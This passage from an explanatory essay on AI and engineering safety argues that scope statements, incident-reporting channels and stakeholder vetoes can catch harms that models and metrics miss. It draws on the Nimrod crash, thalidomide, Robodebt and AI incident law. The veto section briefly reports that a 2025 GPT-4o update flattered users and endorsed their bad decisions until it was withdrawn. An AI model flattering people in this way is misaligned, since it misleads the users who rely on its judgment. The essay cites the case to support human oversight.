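It would be better for the dam's certificate to name its variables and disclaim everything else: "This certificate concerns the water level, inflow and gates. It gives no assurance about people, land or wildlife." That wording would cover the graves even though its author had never heard of them. A list such as "this proof doesn't cover earthquakes or sabotage" would include only omissions that somebody had noticed.

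The statement also has to reach the person who makes the decision. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument that it was safe enough to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and hadn't disclosed this at the handover meeting. The documents showed these gaps, but the customer didn't act on them.

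### Complaints and incident reports

People can complain about a harm without knowing whether a model has a variable for it. Thalidomide is an example from medicine. It went on sale as a sedative in the 1950s, before its makers had established whether it was safe in pregnancy. In 1961, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia separately linked it to severe birth defects they had seen. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so doctors could report suspected side effects of any drug, including effects nobody had predicted.

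Patients can now report to the scheme too. Anthony Avery and colleagues found in 2011 that patients' reports more often described how a reaction had affected their lives, which suggests that letting affected people report brings in different information. But most harm still goes unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, a harm to 50 people would produce three reports, and an official might easily take them for unrelated cases. The share reported could be even lower for a humiliation that the victim is ashamed to describe.

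There is less evidence about AI. The AI Incident Database keeps reports separate from the categories that editors apply to them, so editors can classify old incidents under a new category. This design suits harms that have no name yet. However, the database relies heavily on news coverage, so a journalist has usually noticed the harm first. It therefore provides stronger evidence that known harms recur than that the database itself reveals new ones.

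The legal duties to report are narrower. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and every kind of incident it lists involves death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Act defines serious incidents more broadly than SB 53 does, including serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A dignitary harm could qualify if it involved a breach of such a law, but a harm that no law yet recognises probably would not.

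Even a channel that works may not stop the harm. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for many people whose earnings varied. Many people complained, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a critical report in April 2017. The government kept using the method until November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

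### A veto that needs no variable

A veto can stop a system while people are still working out what is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse bad decisions. By OpenAI's account, the model did well on its standard tests, none of which measured flattery, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, then withdrew it within days as users complained. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good. OpenAI already had a name for this harm, but the testers still noticed a problem that the measurements had missed.

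The people at risk can also hold a veto. Under a 1976 Australian law on Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory, traditional owners can generally refuse consent to mineral exploration. They don't have to put a price on their loss, and a refusal normally bars the applicant for five years. But the federal government can override a refusal in the national interest.

If a system asks for approval too often, people stop paying attention. In a replay of 1,209 harmless sessions, the gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested would have interrupted 1,904 times. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in 2006 that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. A veto is more useful if the system asks rarely, and about changes that people have time to consider.

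Raising a lake is one such change. The dam's owner could be required to announce in plain words, 14 days ahead, that the water will rise from 96 to 99 metres. The families could have the right to halt the plan until an independent person had heard them. The wait would mean losing about 0.15 GWh of the 4 GWh that plan B gains in a year. Nobody would need to put the graves in the model first, but someone who knew about them would have to see the notice.
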